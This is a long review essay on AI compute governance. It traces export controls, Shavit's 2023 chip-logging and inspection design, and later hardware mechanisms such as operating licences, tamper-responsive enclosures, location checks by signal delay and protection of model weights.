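Better algorithms might make chips matter less. Hwang raised this concern in 2018, noting that researchers were trying to train models on far fewer examples and to reuse what a model had already learned. If improvements halve the compute needed for a given ability every year, a model that needs 1,000 chips today will need 125 in three years, and a rule aimed at large buyers may no longer cover it. Hwang added that restrictions could speed up these improvements by giving people a reason to use fewer chips. The reply was that compute would probably remain a key ingredient of effective systems, so the advantage would last for a while, but that policymakers should expect to revise their rules. This answer is reasonable for a rule about the most advanced models, which keep using whatever compute is available, but weaker for a rule about a particular dangerous ability.

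Developers might also spread their hardware over many places to avoid notice. Heim listed this as an open question and asked how fast the connections between data centres would have to be. Chips training one model must constantly exchange results, and for a model with 175 billion weights, one full exchange could be 350 gigabytes. That takes about 0.6 seconds at 600 gigabytes per second, roughly the speed of the links between the best GPUs of the time, and 280 seconds over a 10-gigabit internet connection. Slow connections therefore made distributed training harder in 2021 but did not rule it out, since a developer could exchange results less often or compress them.

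Surveillance worried people for two reasons. Companies and their customers had secrets and private data to protect, so Whittlestone and Clark did not seek inside information, which meant missing whatever a company chose to hide. States feared exposing military weaknesses. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, quoted in Lamberth and Scharre (2023), argued that an inspection open enough to reassure a rival may also show it where to attack. Mittelsteadt's closed zones were meant to reduce that exposure, but they left open the parts that fire the weapon, which a military is likely to be most secretive about.

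The commercial objection to controls was that sellers would lose customers, who would then pay someone else to replace them. Flynn's warning about import substitution was the strategic version of this objection. Supporters of controls could reply that a country needs advanced equipment to make advanced chips, and that the same few allies sold it. Restricting the equipment as well as the chips would make substitution much slower. But equipment makers would also lose sales, and China would have a reason to develop its own machines.

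### The controls of 7 October 2022

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which handles export controls, announced rules that required a licence to sell China the most advanced AI chips and computers containing them. According to Tech Policy Press, the rules used performance thresholds instead of naming companies, and also covered related software and technology. Exporters also needed a licence for less powerful items if they knew the buyer would use them in a supercomputer. The Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductors and Artificial Intelligence* adds that the rules restricted the sale of certain advanced manufacturing equipment to chip makers in China and Macau.

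A chip needed a licence if it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, and if its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length of the numbers in bits, came to at least 4,800. Nvidia's A100 could do 624 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, and 624 × 8 = 4,992, so it was just above the second threshold. Multiplying by the length stopped a company from making a chip look slower by quoting its speed for longer numbers.

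The controls targeted data-centre chips, unlike those Mittelsteadt's inspectors would have looked for. In a 2023 interview, *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era*, Heim said people often imagined the controls were about chips in tanks and rockets, which are closer to the chip in a washing machine.

The controls closely match what CSET had published about concentrated supply. Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, had served on the National Security Commission on AI and worked at the White House from 2021 until a few months before the controls came out. His government roles make it likely that officials knew the arguments, but they do not show who persuaded whom.

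The rules did not restrict remote use. The Congressional Research Service noted that Chinese companies could still train models on chips they rented from cloud providers inside or outside China. The rules required exporters to get a licence, but they did not require chips to have new features for reporting their location, recording their work or checking for permission to run. To comply, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800 within weeks, a version of the A100 whose links to other chips ran at 400 gigabytes per second instead of 600.

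## The 2023 design that joined these ideas

The October 2022 controls applied to advanced chips bound for China whatever their intended use, because nobody could later check how the chips were used. In March 2023, Yonadav Shavit of Harvard University proposed a way to check, and argued that the American and Chinese governments might be able to avoid or reverse such restrictions if they could agree on acceptable uses and verify that Chinese companies kept to them.

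The precedent for Shavit's design was nuclear inspection. A centrifuge that makes reactor fuel can also make material for a bomb if it runs for longer in a different arrangement, so a country cannot prove its intentions by showing its equipment. Since the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) have checked how countries use their equipment. Shavit wanted similarly high confidence that nobody uses a large number of specialised chips for an AI training run that breaks agreed rules.

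The design leaves the rules to governments. They might cap total compute, keep code for cyberattacks out of the training data, or require approval for models that score above some level on a test of dangerous abilities. Inspectors would leave home computers alone and would never see a developer's data or weights. The tradeoff is that the design does not cover small training runs, and Shavit accepted that some of these could also do serious harm, for example by producing a vision system for a terrorist's drone.

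### Fingerprints on the chip

A large model does not fit in one chip's memory, so developers split its weights across many chips, each holding millions or billions of numbers. In Shavit's design, each chip's firmware occasionally pauses the work, copies the chip's share of the weights to the owner's storage, and computes a hash of that share. The firmware either keeps the hash in memory that only the firmware can write to, or signs the hash and sends it to a server that the inspectors trust. The hash commits the owner to those weights without revealing them.

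The pauses come at random moments. If the owner knew the schedule, it could load some innocent weights just before each one.

This part assumes that the chip runs only firmware signed by its maker, that the maker signs only firmware that keeps the log, and that the owner cannot reinstall an older version. Shavit cited Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining as a similar use of firmware, though miners had found ways around it. For chips without attestation hardware, Shavit suggested permanently attaching a main processor that had it.

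The firmware also has to find the weights, which different programs store in different parts of memory. It could log the program along with the memory, so that inspectors could later work out where the weights were. A more intrusive option would be for a trusted server to approve every program in advance, as Apple does for iPhone apps.

A harder problem is that the same chips run climate models and other scientific work, and Shavit knew of no straightforward way to distinguish this work from AI training on the chip itself. Some chips would therefore need an exemption, and an owner could use them for forbidden training. The guarantee would cover only the chips that the owner had agreed to have monitored. Shavit hoped governments would press owners to enrol more of their chips over time.

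### Matching a fingerprint to a training run

An inspector cannot learn anything about an unknown model from the hash of one piece alone. The owner has to supply the transcript of the training run that produced the model, and inspectors test the transcript by replaying parts of it. A genuine transcript shows how much compute the run used and what data went into it. Owners would have to keep transcripts for small runs too, because without one an inspector cannot tell whether a piece came from a small model or a huge one.

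Forged training records had already passed checks that work by replaying the training, and an owner hiding a training run has more means of deceiving a verifier than someone who stole a model. Shavit called the problem of catching such an owner "Proof-of-Training-Transcript" and offered ideas for it but no solution.

The chip could log a hash of the data and settings before training begins. The owner would not yet know which weights the chip will later record, so the owner could not prepare a false transcript that leads to them. Another idea is to require every run to start from random weights generated by a known formula. Otherwise an owner could report a forbidden twelve-week run as twelve permitted one-week runs, each starting where the last one stopped. Inspectors could also keep some of their tests secret, as the IAEA does.

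Transcripts contain what developers most want to hide, so Shavit proposed that the owner hand over only hashes at first. The owner would later load the real files onto a "trusted cluster", a group of computers with no outside connection and no permanent storage. The cluster would check the files against the hashes, replay the chosen segments, test whether the run had followed the rules, and report only whether the owner had passed. The plan assumes that two rival governments can find computers that both trust and that are similar enough to the owner's to repeat its training.

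### How many chips to inspect

Inspectors would pick chips at random from a register of chip owners. They could visit the data centre, or the owner could remove the storage from its servers and send the servers to a neutral site. For each chip, the inspectors would confirm the serial number, read the logged hashes, and look for damage from tampering. The serial number would show that the owner had not secretly resold the chip.

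They need to find only one chip from a forbidden run. As an illustration, suppose that 1 per cent of the chips took part in a hidden run and that all of these hold a fingerprint from it. A chip picked at random has a 99 per cent chance of being innocent, so the chance that *s* chips are all innocent is 0.99 multiplied by itself *s* times. For a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one guilty chip, that product has to fall to 0.1:

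*s = log(0.1) / log(0.99) ≈ 229.1*

The inspectors therefore need to inspect 230 chips. If the hidden run used a tenth as many chips, they would need about ten times as many inspections.

| Share of chips in the hidden run | Inspections for a 90% chance | Inspections for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22 | 44 |
| 1% | 230 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,302 | 4,603 |

For a large stock of chips, these numbers depend on the share used in a run and hardly at all on the total number of chips. But a run of a given size uses a smaller share of a larger stock, so owners with more chips still need more inspections.

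Shavit's own formula accounts for chips that took part but happened not to log anything. If a chip logs once every ten days on average, the chance that it has logged at least once in 30 days is 1 − *e*⁻³, or 95 per cent. In the illustration, this raises the number of inspections from 230 to 242. Shavit gives a nearly identical example, an owner with 1,000 H100s. Ten of those chips could in theory train a model the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, in a year, and catching them would take 243 inspections over that time. If the owner had 100,000 chips, catching a run of the same size would take about 24,300 inspections, but catching one about 400 times as large would take only 60.

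Inspecting chips worldwide might be manageable on this basis. Shavit imagined 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and a limit of about 10²⁵ operations. That would take about 232,000 inspections a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, 232 inspectors would be enough, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. The figure of 1,000 was an assumption, and Shavit recommended that companies practise inspections to get a better idea of the cost. The result also depends heavily on where governments set the limit. By the same method, catching runs the size of GPT-3 would take about 7,300 inspectors.

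The guarantee covers only runs of at least twice the limit. Fingerprints from before a run reaches the limit do not prove a violation, because the owner could have stopped there. Inspectors who want to catch smaller violations can plan inspections around half the official limit, but this requires more inspections.

An owner who spread a run over ten times as many chips for a tenth of the time would make it easier to detect. Each chip would have only a 26 per cent chance of logging a fingerprint in 3 days, but the run would involve 10 per cent of the chips instead of 1, so the share holding evidence would rise from 0.95 to 2.6 per cent. Using fewer chips for longer lowered the chance of detection, but by less than 5 per cent in the cases Shavit examined, because inspectors keep returning while the run continues. Splitting the run among several companies would hide it better. To counter this,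 inspectors would have to treat all the companies as a single owner, which again means more inspections.

### Counting the chips

This arithmetic holds only if the register is complete. An owner with 100,000 registered chips and 5,000 secret ones could train a model on the secret chips and still pass every inspection.

Shavit proposed to build the register by tracking chips from the factories where they are made. In 2023 fewer than two dozen plants could make chips with features of 14 nanometres or smaller, the kind that efficient training needs. A group of governments would watch the production lines and follow each wafer through cutting and packaging to the final buyer. If anything went missing, the last holder would be responsible. The method assumes that the countries with the factories will cooperate and that nobody can build a new factory in secret. Monitoring sales of lithography machines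 would help guard against secret factories.

The register would come too late for hundreds of thousands of chips already sold. Many lacked the necessary security features, and governments might not be able to find them. Shavit expected these older chips to matter less as newer ones overtook them.

A complete register would still be useless if the chips' logs were unreliable. A government might secretly alter the chips during manufacture, or persuade the chip maker to sign firmware that could turn the log off. Shavit suggested that chips use a root of trust with a published design, which rivals could examine. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Microsoft had already agreed to adopt one called Caliptra. However, publishing a design does not prove that a factory followed it, and Shavit left supply-chain attacks outside the paper's scope.

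### What the paper cites

The 70 works in Shavit's reference list show several influences on the design, most clearly proof-of-learning. Shavit took the training transcript and the method of replaying segments from Jia and colleagues, and cited Fang and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues for the attacks on proof-of-learning.

Shavit does not cite the 2020 report on verifiable claims, but does thank Miles Brundage and Shahar Avin, who led that report, for comments on the draft. The link between the two works is therefore through these people. Shavit does cite the 2018 report on malicious uses, but only for the general danger of misuse.

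Shavit cited Mittelsteadt's brief once, in a group of three works on whether AI arms control is feasible and desirable. The brief had also proposed comparing hashes between inspections, but Shavit did not credit it for the idea. The list omits Gubrud and Altmann's sealed weapon records, which resemble the chip logs even more closely.

Shavit's paper took components more than ideas from trusted hardware. It cites Caliptra, Google's similar OpenTitan project, research on tamper-evident processors, and Nvidia's description of the H100. The TPM appears only in the title of a 2012 paper on protecting one from physical attack, which Shavit used as evidence that attackers might steal a chip's keys. The paper cites neither the critics of trusted computing nor Alkabani and Koushanfar's work on chip locks.

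The plan for inspections came from arms control. Its main source was Mauricio Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), which Shavit cited before it was published for the idea that governments could monitor chip factories much as they monitor the production of nuclear fuel, for instance with cameras on key machines. Baker found that verifying nuclear and AI agreements probably have a lot in common, including well-resourced cheaters, secrets to protect, and national stocks of equipment with peaceful uses. But Baker thought states would accept less burden from checks on AI, because they gave it a lower priority.

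### What was new

Almost every component existed before 2023, but Jia and colleagues started with a model that the verifier had already seen. An inspector looking for a secret run does not know that the model exists, and a developer can hand over perfect transcripts of all its legal runs without mentioning the illegal one. The logged fingerprints can expose such a run because the owner has to explain every fingerprint that inspectors find. Random sampling makes it risky to hide a chip's log, and the chip itself is hard to hide because of the register.

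Shavit also wanted to check large training runs when the operator was a government. Earlier plans for checking governments had concerned finished weapons, and confidential computing mainly served the customers of data centres.

The design depends on that government's consent, because it does not disable anything and the government can refuse to let inspectors in. The other governments would treat a refusal as a sign of guilt.

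### The open problems since 2023

Shavit next worked on how to make transcripts that an owner cannot fake. In July 2023, Choi, Shavit and colleagues wrote that the March paper "defines, but does not solve" this problem. Their tests reduced the computation needed for checking, but they concentrated on data and did not verify all the training settings. They warned that a cheat might disguise a suspicious jump in the weights by secretly lowering the learning rate for a while. They also assumed that the verifier could see everything, and left secrecy to later work.

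Liu and Sharma's *Training Witnesses* (2026) made more progress on reducing overhead. Their software records a compressed fingerprint of the weights and a hash of the data at every training step, and links each record to the one before. It also repeats a random 1 per cent of the steps. By the same arithmetic as for chip inspections, if a trainer falsifies 230 steps, the software has about a 90 per cent chance of repeating at least one of them. Training a model with 2 billion weights took at most 19 per cent longer with this method. The method also caught added data, which the tests of Choi and colleagues often miss.

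That is an advance for Liu and Sharma's purpose of letting researchers trust one another's results. It does less to solve Shavit's problem, because the recording software runs on the trainer's own machine and they assume that the trainer cannot forge or alter it. A government hiding a training run would attack that software first. Liu and Sharma also tested the method on pairs of GPUs, while a leading model uses thousands of chips.

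Logging on the chip itself has moved more slowly. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) credits the idea to Shavit, rates its feasibility as "medium", and puts it one to five years away. It suggests trying the method on existing chips, even though their security is weaker. To protect secrecy when part of a run is replayed, it still has the operator send the whole transcript to a data centre that both sides trust.

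Researchers are also still studying how to distinguish AI training from other work. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) includes a separate analysis of non-AI work in AI data centres and a chapter on open problems in verification.

Even a perfect version of Shavit's system would show only how a developer trained a model. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that independent experts can confirm, while there is no comparable way to detect harmful outcomes from AI in advance. Governments would need such a test to decide which training runs to forbid. Shavit acknowledged in 2023 that nobody could reliably predict a model's abilities from the scale of its training.

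## Ideas that chip proposals kept, 2024–2026

Shavit's 2023 design could show how an owner had used a chip but could not stop the chip. Most later designs can do both. Many of their parts resemble suggestions from the earlier AI-policy reports, though the later papers seldom cite them.

### What the later authors cited

Five documents set out most of the newer mechanisms. CNAS published *Secure, Governable Chips* in January 2024. RAND's *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (Kulp and others, 2024) looked for features that might exempt a chip from US export controls. *Interim Report* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposed flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, in which a second processor beside the AI chip enforces rules that can change over time. O'Gara and colleagues surveyed four kinds of mechanism in 2025, and Ansari rated 20 mechanisms in April 2026 by how close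 they were to working.

The documents share several authors, so ideas passed easily from one to the next. Onni Aarne worked on the CNAS report and on flexHEGs, Gabriel Kulp on the RAND report and the 2025 survey, and James Petrie on flexHEGs, the survey and two separate licence designs. It is harder to tell what the authors took from work before 2023.

Proof-of-learning reached the chip designers mainly through Shavit. Petrie and colleagues cite Shavit's paper for ways of checking a training run afterwards, and O'Gara and colleagues cite it for training transcripts. CNAS cites the follow-up paper by Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud as a possible way to verify a dataset. Ansari, however, also cites Jia and colleagues directly.

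Later proposals drew much less visibly on the 2018 and 2020 reports. Neither O'Gara and colleagues nor Ansari cites them. The flexHEG *Memo* (2024) cites only three works on governing hardware: the CNAS report, the RAND report and the paper by Sastry and colleagues. Brundage and Avin co-wrote that last paper, so the *Memo* is indirectly linked to the earlier reports, but through shared authors rather than a cited mechanism.

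The table grades each link, counting a named product or an earlier technical work as a citation.

| Earlier idea | Later form | Evidence for the link |
|---|---|---|
| Remote attestation, from trusted computing | Signed reports, plus a block on outdated firmware | Citation: CNAS names the TPM among its precedents |
| Secure enclaves on AI chips (2020 report) | Enclaves used to check the chip's owner | Citation of existing products; similarity only to the 2020 report |
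| Access restrictions in hardware (2018 report) | Operating licences | Similarity only to the 2018 report; a shared author with Heim's 2021 questions |
| Tamper-evident AI hardware (2018 report) | Enclosures that disable the chip | Citation of cryptographic hardware; similarity only to the 2018 report |
| Software properties fixed in a chip (2018 report) | Updatable rules on a separate processor | Similarity only |
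| Training transcripts and logged fingerprints | Running records of the compute behind a model | Citation of Shavit |

*Trusted Chips*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes governable AI chips as an expansion of the idea of trusted microcontrollers, which are small self-contained processors. This suggests another precursor, but the comparison is an outside observer's and cannot show what the designers had in mind.

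### Attestation that can stop a chip

A TPM records changes to a PC's software but doesn't stop the altered PC from starting. In CNAS's example design, by contrast, every high-performance data-centre AI chip has a hardened security module that blocks the chip unless its firmware is valid and up to date. Owners would therefore have to install security fixes. They also could not delay an update that added monitoring until just before an inspection, as Shavit had worried they might.

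The signed reports would also cover more. The 2020 paper had noted that a device could attest to how long a computation took. O'Gara and colleagues describe chips that would sign a measurement of the work itself, such as the number of clock cycles. According to Ansari, the H100 already counts arithmetic operations, memory accesses and data sent over its links. But these counters are meant for debugging and improving speed, and the user can reset them. An owner could train a model for nine days, reset the counter, work for one more day, and obtain a signed report of only one day's work. A meter for inspections would have to keep its count through resets and power cuts.

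Even an accurate meter does not show what the work was. Ansari cites software that recognised AI training from signs such as power consumption and network traffic, with 95 per cent accuracy across ten model designs. Nobody had systematically tested it against users trying to disguise their work, for example by adding pointless calculations.

Petrie and colleagues would let the owner review any information before it left a flexHEG device. The original TPM gave owners roughly the same right, as they could withhold a report but not falsify one. Schoen's old objection, that owners would come under heavy pressure to comply, still applies. CNAS says operating licences would be useful when, for example, a user refuses to take part in a legally required check.

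### Enclaves and locked models

The 2020 report recommended secure enclaves on AI accelerators, and the H100 included them, so designers after 2023 could start from a working product. Petrie and colleagues describe a flexHEG as an improved and extended form of confidential computing, and would use the same kind of encryption to make messages between many chips trustworthy.

One obstacle is scale. Nvidia's later confidential mode covers eight GPUs at a time, while a leading training run uses thousands, so an auditor would need a way to combine reports from a large network of enclaves. O'Gara and colleagues list this as a research problem. They also question whether every mechanism needs an enclave. A chip may need only a small cryptographic module to sign a meter reading. Such a module has fewer functions to attack and can be better isolated from the rest of the chip. A confidential test of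 a model would still require an enclave.

Petrie and colleagues proposed a looser version of the 2020 report's boldest suggestion, a model that can never leave its chip. They would encrypt a model's weights so that only approved chips could decrypt them, and only while those chips enforced certain rules. For instance, a developer could send a model to 5,000 chips that all had to apply a filter for dangerous requests. Someone who stole the encrypted file could not run it on unapproved chips. This makes it practical to run many copies, but an outsider could still imitate the model by sending it enough queries, a danger that the 2018 report had noted.

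In a story about CNAS's proposals, *Wired* (2024) reported on a demonstration built in November 2023 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, and Mithril Security, a start-up. The demonstration showed how the security module of an ordinary Intel processor could block unauthorised use of an AI model.

Researchers still keep breaking enclaves, a weakness that the 2020 authors acknowledged. Ansari lists several attacks on Intel's SGX and quotes RAND's warning that the H100's features "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack". An inspector who suspects the chips' owner cannot accept that risk, though a cloud customer usually can.

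### From access restrictions to operating licences

The 2018 appendix mentioned access restrictions in only part of one sentence. By 2024, they had become a design with three components: a meter that counts the chip's work, a licence that sets an allowance, and a throttle that slows the chip when the allowance runs out. O'Gara and colleagues credit Kulp and others with proposing such licences for AI governance, and Petrie with a specific design.

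Lennart Heim, who co-wrote the RAND report, had asked in 2021 whether anyone could turn off hardware remotely, so the link between that question and RAND's licences is Heim himself. O'Gara and colleagues also compare the licences to Intel On Demand and to secure boot, which stops a device from starting if its firmware lacks a valid signature. They do not cite the locked chips of 2007, which worked on a similar principle.

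Suppose a chip in a data centre has nearly used up its current licence. A new cycle would go as follows.

1. The owner asks the licence provider, perhaps a regulator, for a new licence and gives the chip's permanent ID number.
2. If the provider agrees, it writes a short file with the chip's ID, a licence number and an allowance of work. It signs the file with its private key.
3. The owner loads the file onto the chip. The chip checks the signature with the provider's public key, which the manufacturer has stored in memory that nobody can change. It also checks that the ID is its own, so one licence cannot serve two chips.
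4. The chip compares the licence number with the last one it accepted. If that was 17, it accepts 18 and saves the new number. It rejects 17 and anything lower, since the owner could otherwise reuse an old licence.
5. A meter reduces the allowance as the chip works. When the allowance reaches zero, the licence expires, and the chip slows down or stops until the owner obtains licence 19.

The chip can do all its checks without contacting the provider. Petrie favours clock cycles as the unit of work because they are fairly easy to count and closely track the amount of calculation. A chip running at 1.5 billion cycles a second uses about 3.9 × 10¹⁵ cycles in 30 days, so a licence for that many cycles would last a month of continuous work. In RAND's version, as Ansari describes it, an expired licence leaves the chip with 1 per cent of its performance, so a 30-day job would take more than eight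 years.

If a licence grants an allowance with no end date, an owner who collected 12 monthly licences in advance could keep using the chip for a year after the provider stopped issuing them. O'Gara and colleagues suggest adding a protected clock so that each licence can also expire on a set date. An attacker might then try to slow the clock by changing the temperature or interfering with the power supply.

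The counter also has to keep its value when the power is off. Flash memory can do this, but it is slow and wears out, so the chip cannot save every change. If it saved once an hour, an owner could repeatedly cut the power after 59 minutes, and none of that work would be counted. One remedy is a capacitor with enough charge for a last save. Another is to round the count up at each start, in this case by adding a full hour, so that the owner gains nothing by cutting the power.

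Petrie's 2025 off-switch design repeats the licence check in many small blocks across the chip. Each block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use 400 million, or 0.5 per cent of the H100's 80 billion. Ansari thinks 40,000 may be too few once designers add protection against attackers who infer the key from power use or disrupt the check with a sudden change in voltage.

The 2018 appendix did not say who would grant permission, and later designs have not settled this either. Anyone who controls the signing key can withhold licences from every chip that needs one, and a thief who copies the key can issue them. O’Gara and colleagues treat the choice of licence provider as mainly a policy question. Engineers could help by making chips require signatures from several parties, but each extra signature makes honest users more likely to lose access.

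### Enclosures that react to tampering

Later designers took their ideas for tamper protection from cryptographic hardware, the same source used in the 2018 appendix. Petrie and colleagues point out that secure enclosures have protected cryptographic chips for more than 20 years and that IBM sells devices with the highest US rating for physical security.

Shavit wanted inspectors to find signs of tampering later, whereas a flexHEG would respond immediately. Unlike a seal that only reveals tampering, this response could hinder a government that did not mind being caught. The device's enclosure might contain a fine conducting mesh whose electrical properties change if somebody drills through it. The device would then erase its secret keys and blow large numbers of tiny fuses on the AI chip, permanently disabling it. A battery would keep the sensors working while the chip was unplugged, and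 losing battery power would also trigger the response.

Cryptographic chips give off little heat, whereas a GPU may give off 700 watts. Petrie and colleagues calculated that inside a copper enclosure two centimetres thick, a chip producing this much heat would be about 42°C hotter than the outer surface, or 62°C if the surface were kept at 20°C. The cooling looks possible, but an enclosure also has to fit existing racks and leave room for fast connections.

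False alarms could matter as much as attacks. If each chip averaged one false alarm per century, a data centre with 10,000 chips would have about 100 a year. Each could destroy a chip and might also interrupt a training run.

CNAS suggested starting with tamper-evident chips in places that inspectors could visit, then adding stronger protection in later generations. It estimated that leading firms could secure the hardware adequately in 18 months to four years. Petrie and colleagues were less sure, writing that it was unclear whether a state could defeat the best enclosures or what each attack would cost.

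The manufacturer is still the hardest party to guard against, as it was in 2018, because an enclosure protects whatever the factory puts inside it. Petrie and colleagues propose open designs and random inspections of the supply chain. Their separate processor creates another vulnerability, since someone who intercepted AI chips before assembly could use them without restrictions. To prevent this, the manufacturer could pair each AI chip with one secure processor, so that the chip would not work without it.

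### Rules that can change

In 2018 Brundage and colleagues imagined building a safety property permanently into a chip that would break if anyone tampered with it. The flexHEG design also self-destructs if tampered with, but it puts its rules in the firmware of a separate processor instead of building them in permanently. Aarne and Petrie later called this processor a guarantee processor.

This processor sits between the AI chip and the outside world and can read what goes in and out. A connection called an interlock prevents the AI chip from running instructions the processor has not approved. The processor can therefore enforce rules about the AI chip's work, such as a limit on training compute or a requirement to test a model periodically.

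To apply a compute limit across many chips, each chip would send its results with a signed receipt for the total compute used to produce them. Suppose a saved model has taken 100 units of compute. One chip uses 3 more units to calculate an improvement to it, and another uses 5. When a third chip combines their results, its receipt should show 108 units plus the compute used to combine them. Adding the incoming totals, 103 and 105, would count the first 100 units twice. If the limit were 107, the third chip would refuse to combine the results.

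These receipts replace much of the work that Shavit assigned to inspectors. Petrie and colleagues cite Shavit's approach as a fallback for rules too complicated to check while the chip is running. Tracing receipts back to the random starting weights also gives one answer to the 2020 report's question of how to count a model that somebody else had partly trained.

Governments could change the rules by signing new firmware. Each processor would accept an update only if enough authorised parties had signed it, for example three out of five. A thief with two of the keys could not change the rules, but any three governments could block an update by refusing to sign. If all five had to sign, a single government could block it.

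Blocked updates matter because the device might stop working unless it installs one regularly, perhaps every three months. In 2002, Stallman warned about computers that would download new rules and lose functions if the downloads stopped. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge the same danger, though this doesn't show that they got the idea from him. They suggest always letting owners return to a basic set of rules, such as a limit on the number of connected chips. This would protect owners from ever-stricter rules, but it would also let them escape any later rule, so the basic set would have to be strict enough to make that safe.

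The *Memo* presents local enforcement as a way to do without chip registers and inspections. This approach would require flexHEGs on all high-performance AI chips, and it would not cover the many chips already in use. The *Memo* expresses hope for compelling prototypes by the end of 2025. Petrie and colleagues were working on a demonstration built from ordinary parts for under $5,000 per unit, but did not intend it to meet all of their security requirements. In April 2026 Ansari wrote that nobody had fabricated the flexHEG design or tested it against physical attacks.

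### Location checks by signal delay

The method of checking where an AI chip is comes from internet research, and the 2018 and 2020 reports did not suggest it. By 2001, engineers were estimating the positions of distant computers from message delays, work that O'Gara and colleagues cite directly. In 2004, Gueye and others drew circles around servers in known places and estimated that the target was where the circles overlapped. In 2015, Abdou and others used three servers to test whether a computer was really inside the triangle between them.

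For an AI chip, the server would also send a random challenge for the chip to sign with its own secret key. Suppose the server is 2,000 kilometres from the nearest country where the chip is forbidden, and the reply takes 12 milliseconds. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, and the signal had to go both ways:

*12 × 300 / 2 = 1,800 km*

The chip is at most 1,800 kilometres from the server, so it cannot be in the forbidden country.

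A chip in a permitted country can still fail the test, because signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light and cables rarely run straight. If the chip is 1,000 kilometres away but the cable is 1,500 kilometres long, the round trip takes 15 milliseconds. By the same formula, the chip could be up to 2,250 kilometres away, so the test can't rule out the forbidden country. A server closer to the chip would usually solve this. Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen servers would be enough and would cost under $1 million over several years, and rates the software version as near-term.

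The speed-of-light limit prevents a chip on an unusually fast private line from appearing closer to the server than it is. Assuming typical internet speeds would give officials a more precise position, but such a line could then mislead them. Slowing the reply does not help a cheat either, because officials can treat a late reply as a failed test. The more serious attack is to copy the chip's secret key onto another device and leave that device near the server. Location checks therefore depend on the same root of trust as remote attestation.

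In May 2025, members of the US Congress introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks on export-controlled AI chips, but it had not become law by the end of that year. Ansari notes that legal compute thresholds, such as the EU AI Act's 10²⁵ operations, rely on developers' own figures.

### Limits on connecting chips

A large training run needs fast connections as well as many chips, so a regulator could limit connection speed without slowing the chips themselves. This idea owes more to export policy than to earlier AI-policy reports. The US rules of October 2022 used connection speed as one test of whether a chip needed a licence. According to Ansari, a proposal to limit communication outside an approved group to less than 1 gigabyte per second came from a Commerce Department request for comments. Heim, who later co-wrote the RAND report, asked in 2021 how fast connections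 would have to be for training across several sites, but the question did not include a mechanism.

RAND's version, called a fixed set, lets chips communicate quickly only with others in the same group, or pod. This design is simple, but chips in large clusters fail fairly often, and an owner would need a secure way to replace failed chips. O'Gara and colleagues also describe an adjustable cap. Each chip would have a cryptographic identity and check its partners before exchanging data. A regulator could raise or lower the number of partners each chip is allowed.

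Encryption could enforce either limit, since a chip without the right key could not read the other chips' messages. The H100 can encrypt its link to the main processor, but it would probably need similar hardware to encrypt the fast links between GPUs. Nvidia's eight-GPU confidential mode leaves those links unencrypted for speed, so it lacks the encryption that a cluster limit needs most.

An attacker might not have to compromise every chip. In one common training method, each pod works on different data, and the pods then average their results. O’Gara and colleagues warn that a few compromised chips could carry those averages between pods meant to be separate. An attack costing $50,000 per chip would total $500 million for 10,000 chips but only $500,000 for ten.

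The owner could also obey the speed limit and communicate less often. For a model with 175 billion weights, one full exchange might be 350 gigabytes, which takes nearly six minutes at 1 gigabyte per second. Doing this after every training step would be too slow to be practical. But Ansari cites INTELLECT-1, a model trained across distant sites that exchanged results once every 38 minutes. At that interval, a six-minute exchange would take about 13 per cent of the total time. It is unclear whether such infrequent exchanges would work for the most advanced models, and Ansari rates connection limits built into chips as speculative.

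## Ideas that were dropped or moved off the chip

Several early suggestions never became features of an AI chip. Copy limits returned for a different purpose, protection against theft. Compute accounting and computing time for academics continued as policies that don't rely on chip features. Some elements of the proposal to slow chip manufacture survive in plans for monitoring factories. The recent surveys of AI chip mechanisms include no apparent successor to sealed weapon records or the owner override.

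Those surveys are a limited guide. Ansari took the 20 mechanisms from work published between 2022 and 2026 on governing compute, and O'Gara and colleagues state that their list is not exhaustive. An idea can be missing from both because it belongs to another field, even if no one has shown it to be wrong. Authors also rarely explain why they left something out, so the reasons mostly have to be inferred.

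### Copy limits and protection against theft

In 2018 Brundage and colleagues imagined a chip that would release a model only after deleting its own copy, so that someone could control how many copies existed. Later work uses similar hardware to prevent model theft. A 2024 RAND report on securing model weights describes five levels of protection. At the second level, meant to stop ordinary professional hackers, a developer keeps every copy of the weights on a small number of monitored systems. At the fourth, meant to stop most state-sponsored attacks, hardware also limits how fast data can leave the machines that store the weights.

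The cap on outgoing data works because a model is much bigger than its answers. Suppose the weights take up a terabyte and a server answers 20 people at once, sending each about 200 bytes of text a second. If the hardware limits the server to the 4,000 bytes a second this requires, a thief who takes over the whole connection will need almost eight years to copy the weights. But a company with 10,000 simultaneous users would need 500 such servers, each with its own copy of the weights. A thief who controlled all of them could take a different five-hundredth from each and finish in under six days. The number of copies therefore still matters, but as a weakness in the owner's defences rather than something for a regulator to limit.

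*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) proposes a "secure weight module", the closest match to the 2020 report's guarantee that a model never leaves its chip. The module would store the weights and do all the calculations needed to run the model inside one tamper-resistant enclosure. The weights would go into write-once memory, and fixed circuits would carry them only to the part of the chip that does the calculations. The module would have no operating system and no general-purpose commands that an attacker could use to copy the weights. Before loading a model, the developer would use remote attestation to check that the module was genuine.

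Nobody has built a cryptographic module of this kind, which would have to enclose the equivalent of a full GPU. Existing modules enclose fairly simple chips. Gekker and colleagues estimated that a complete module was several years from production.

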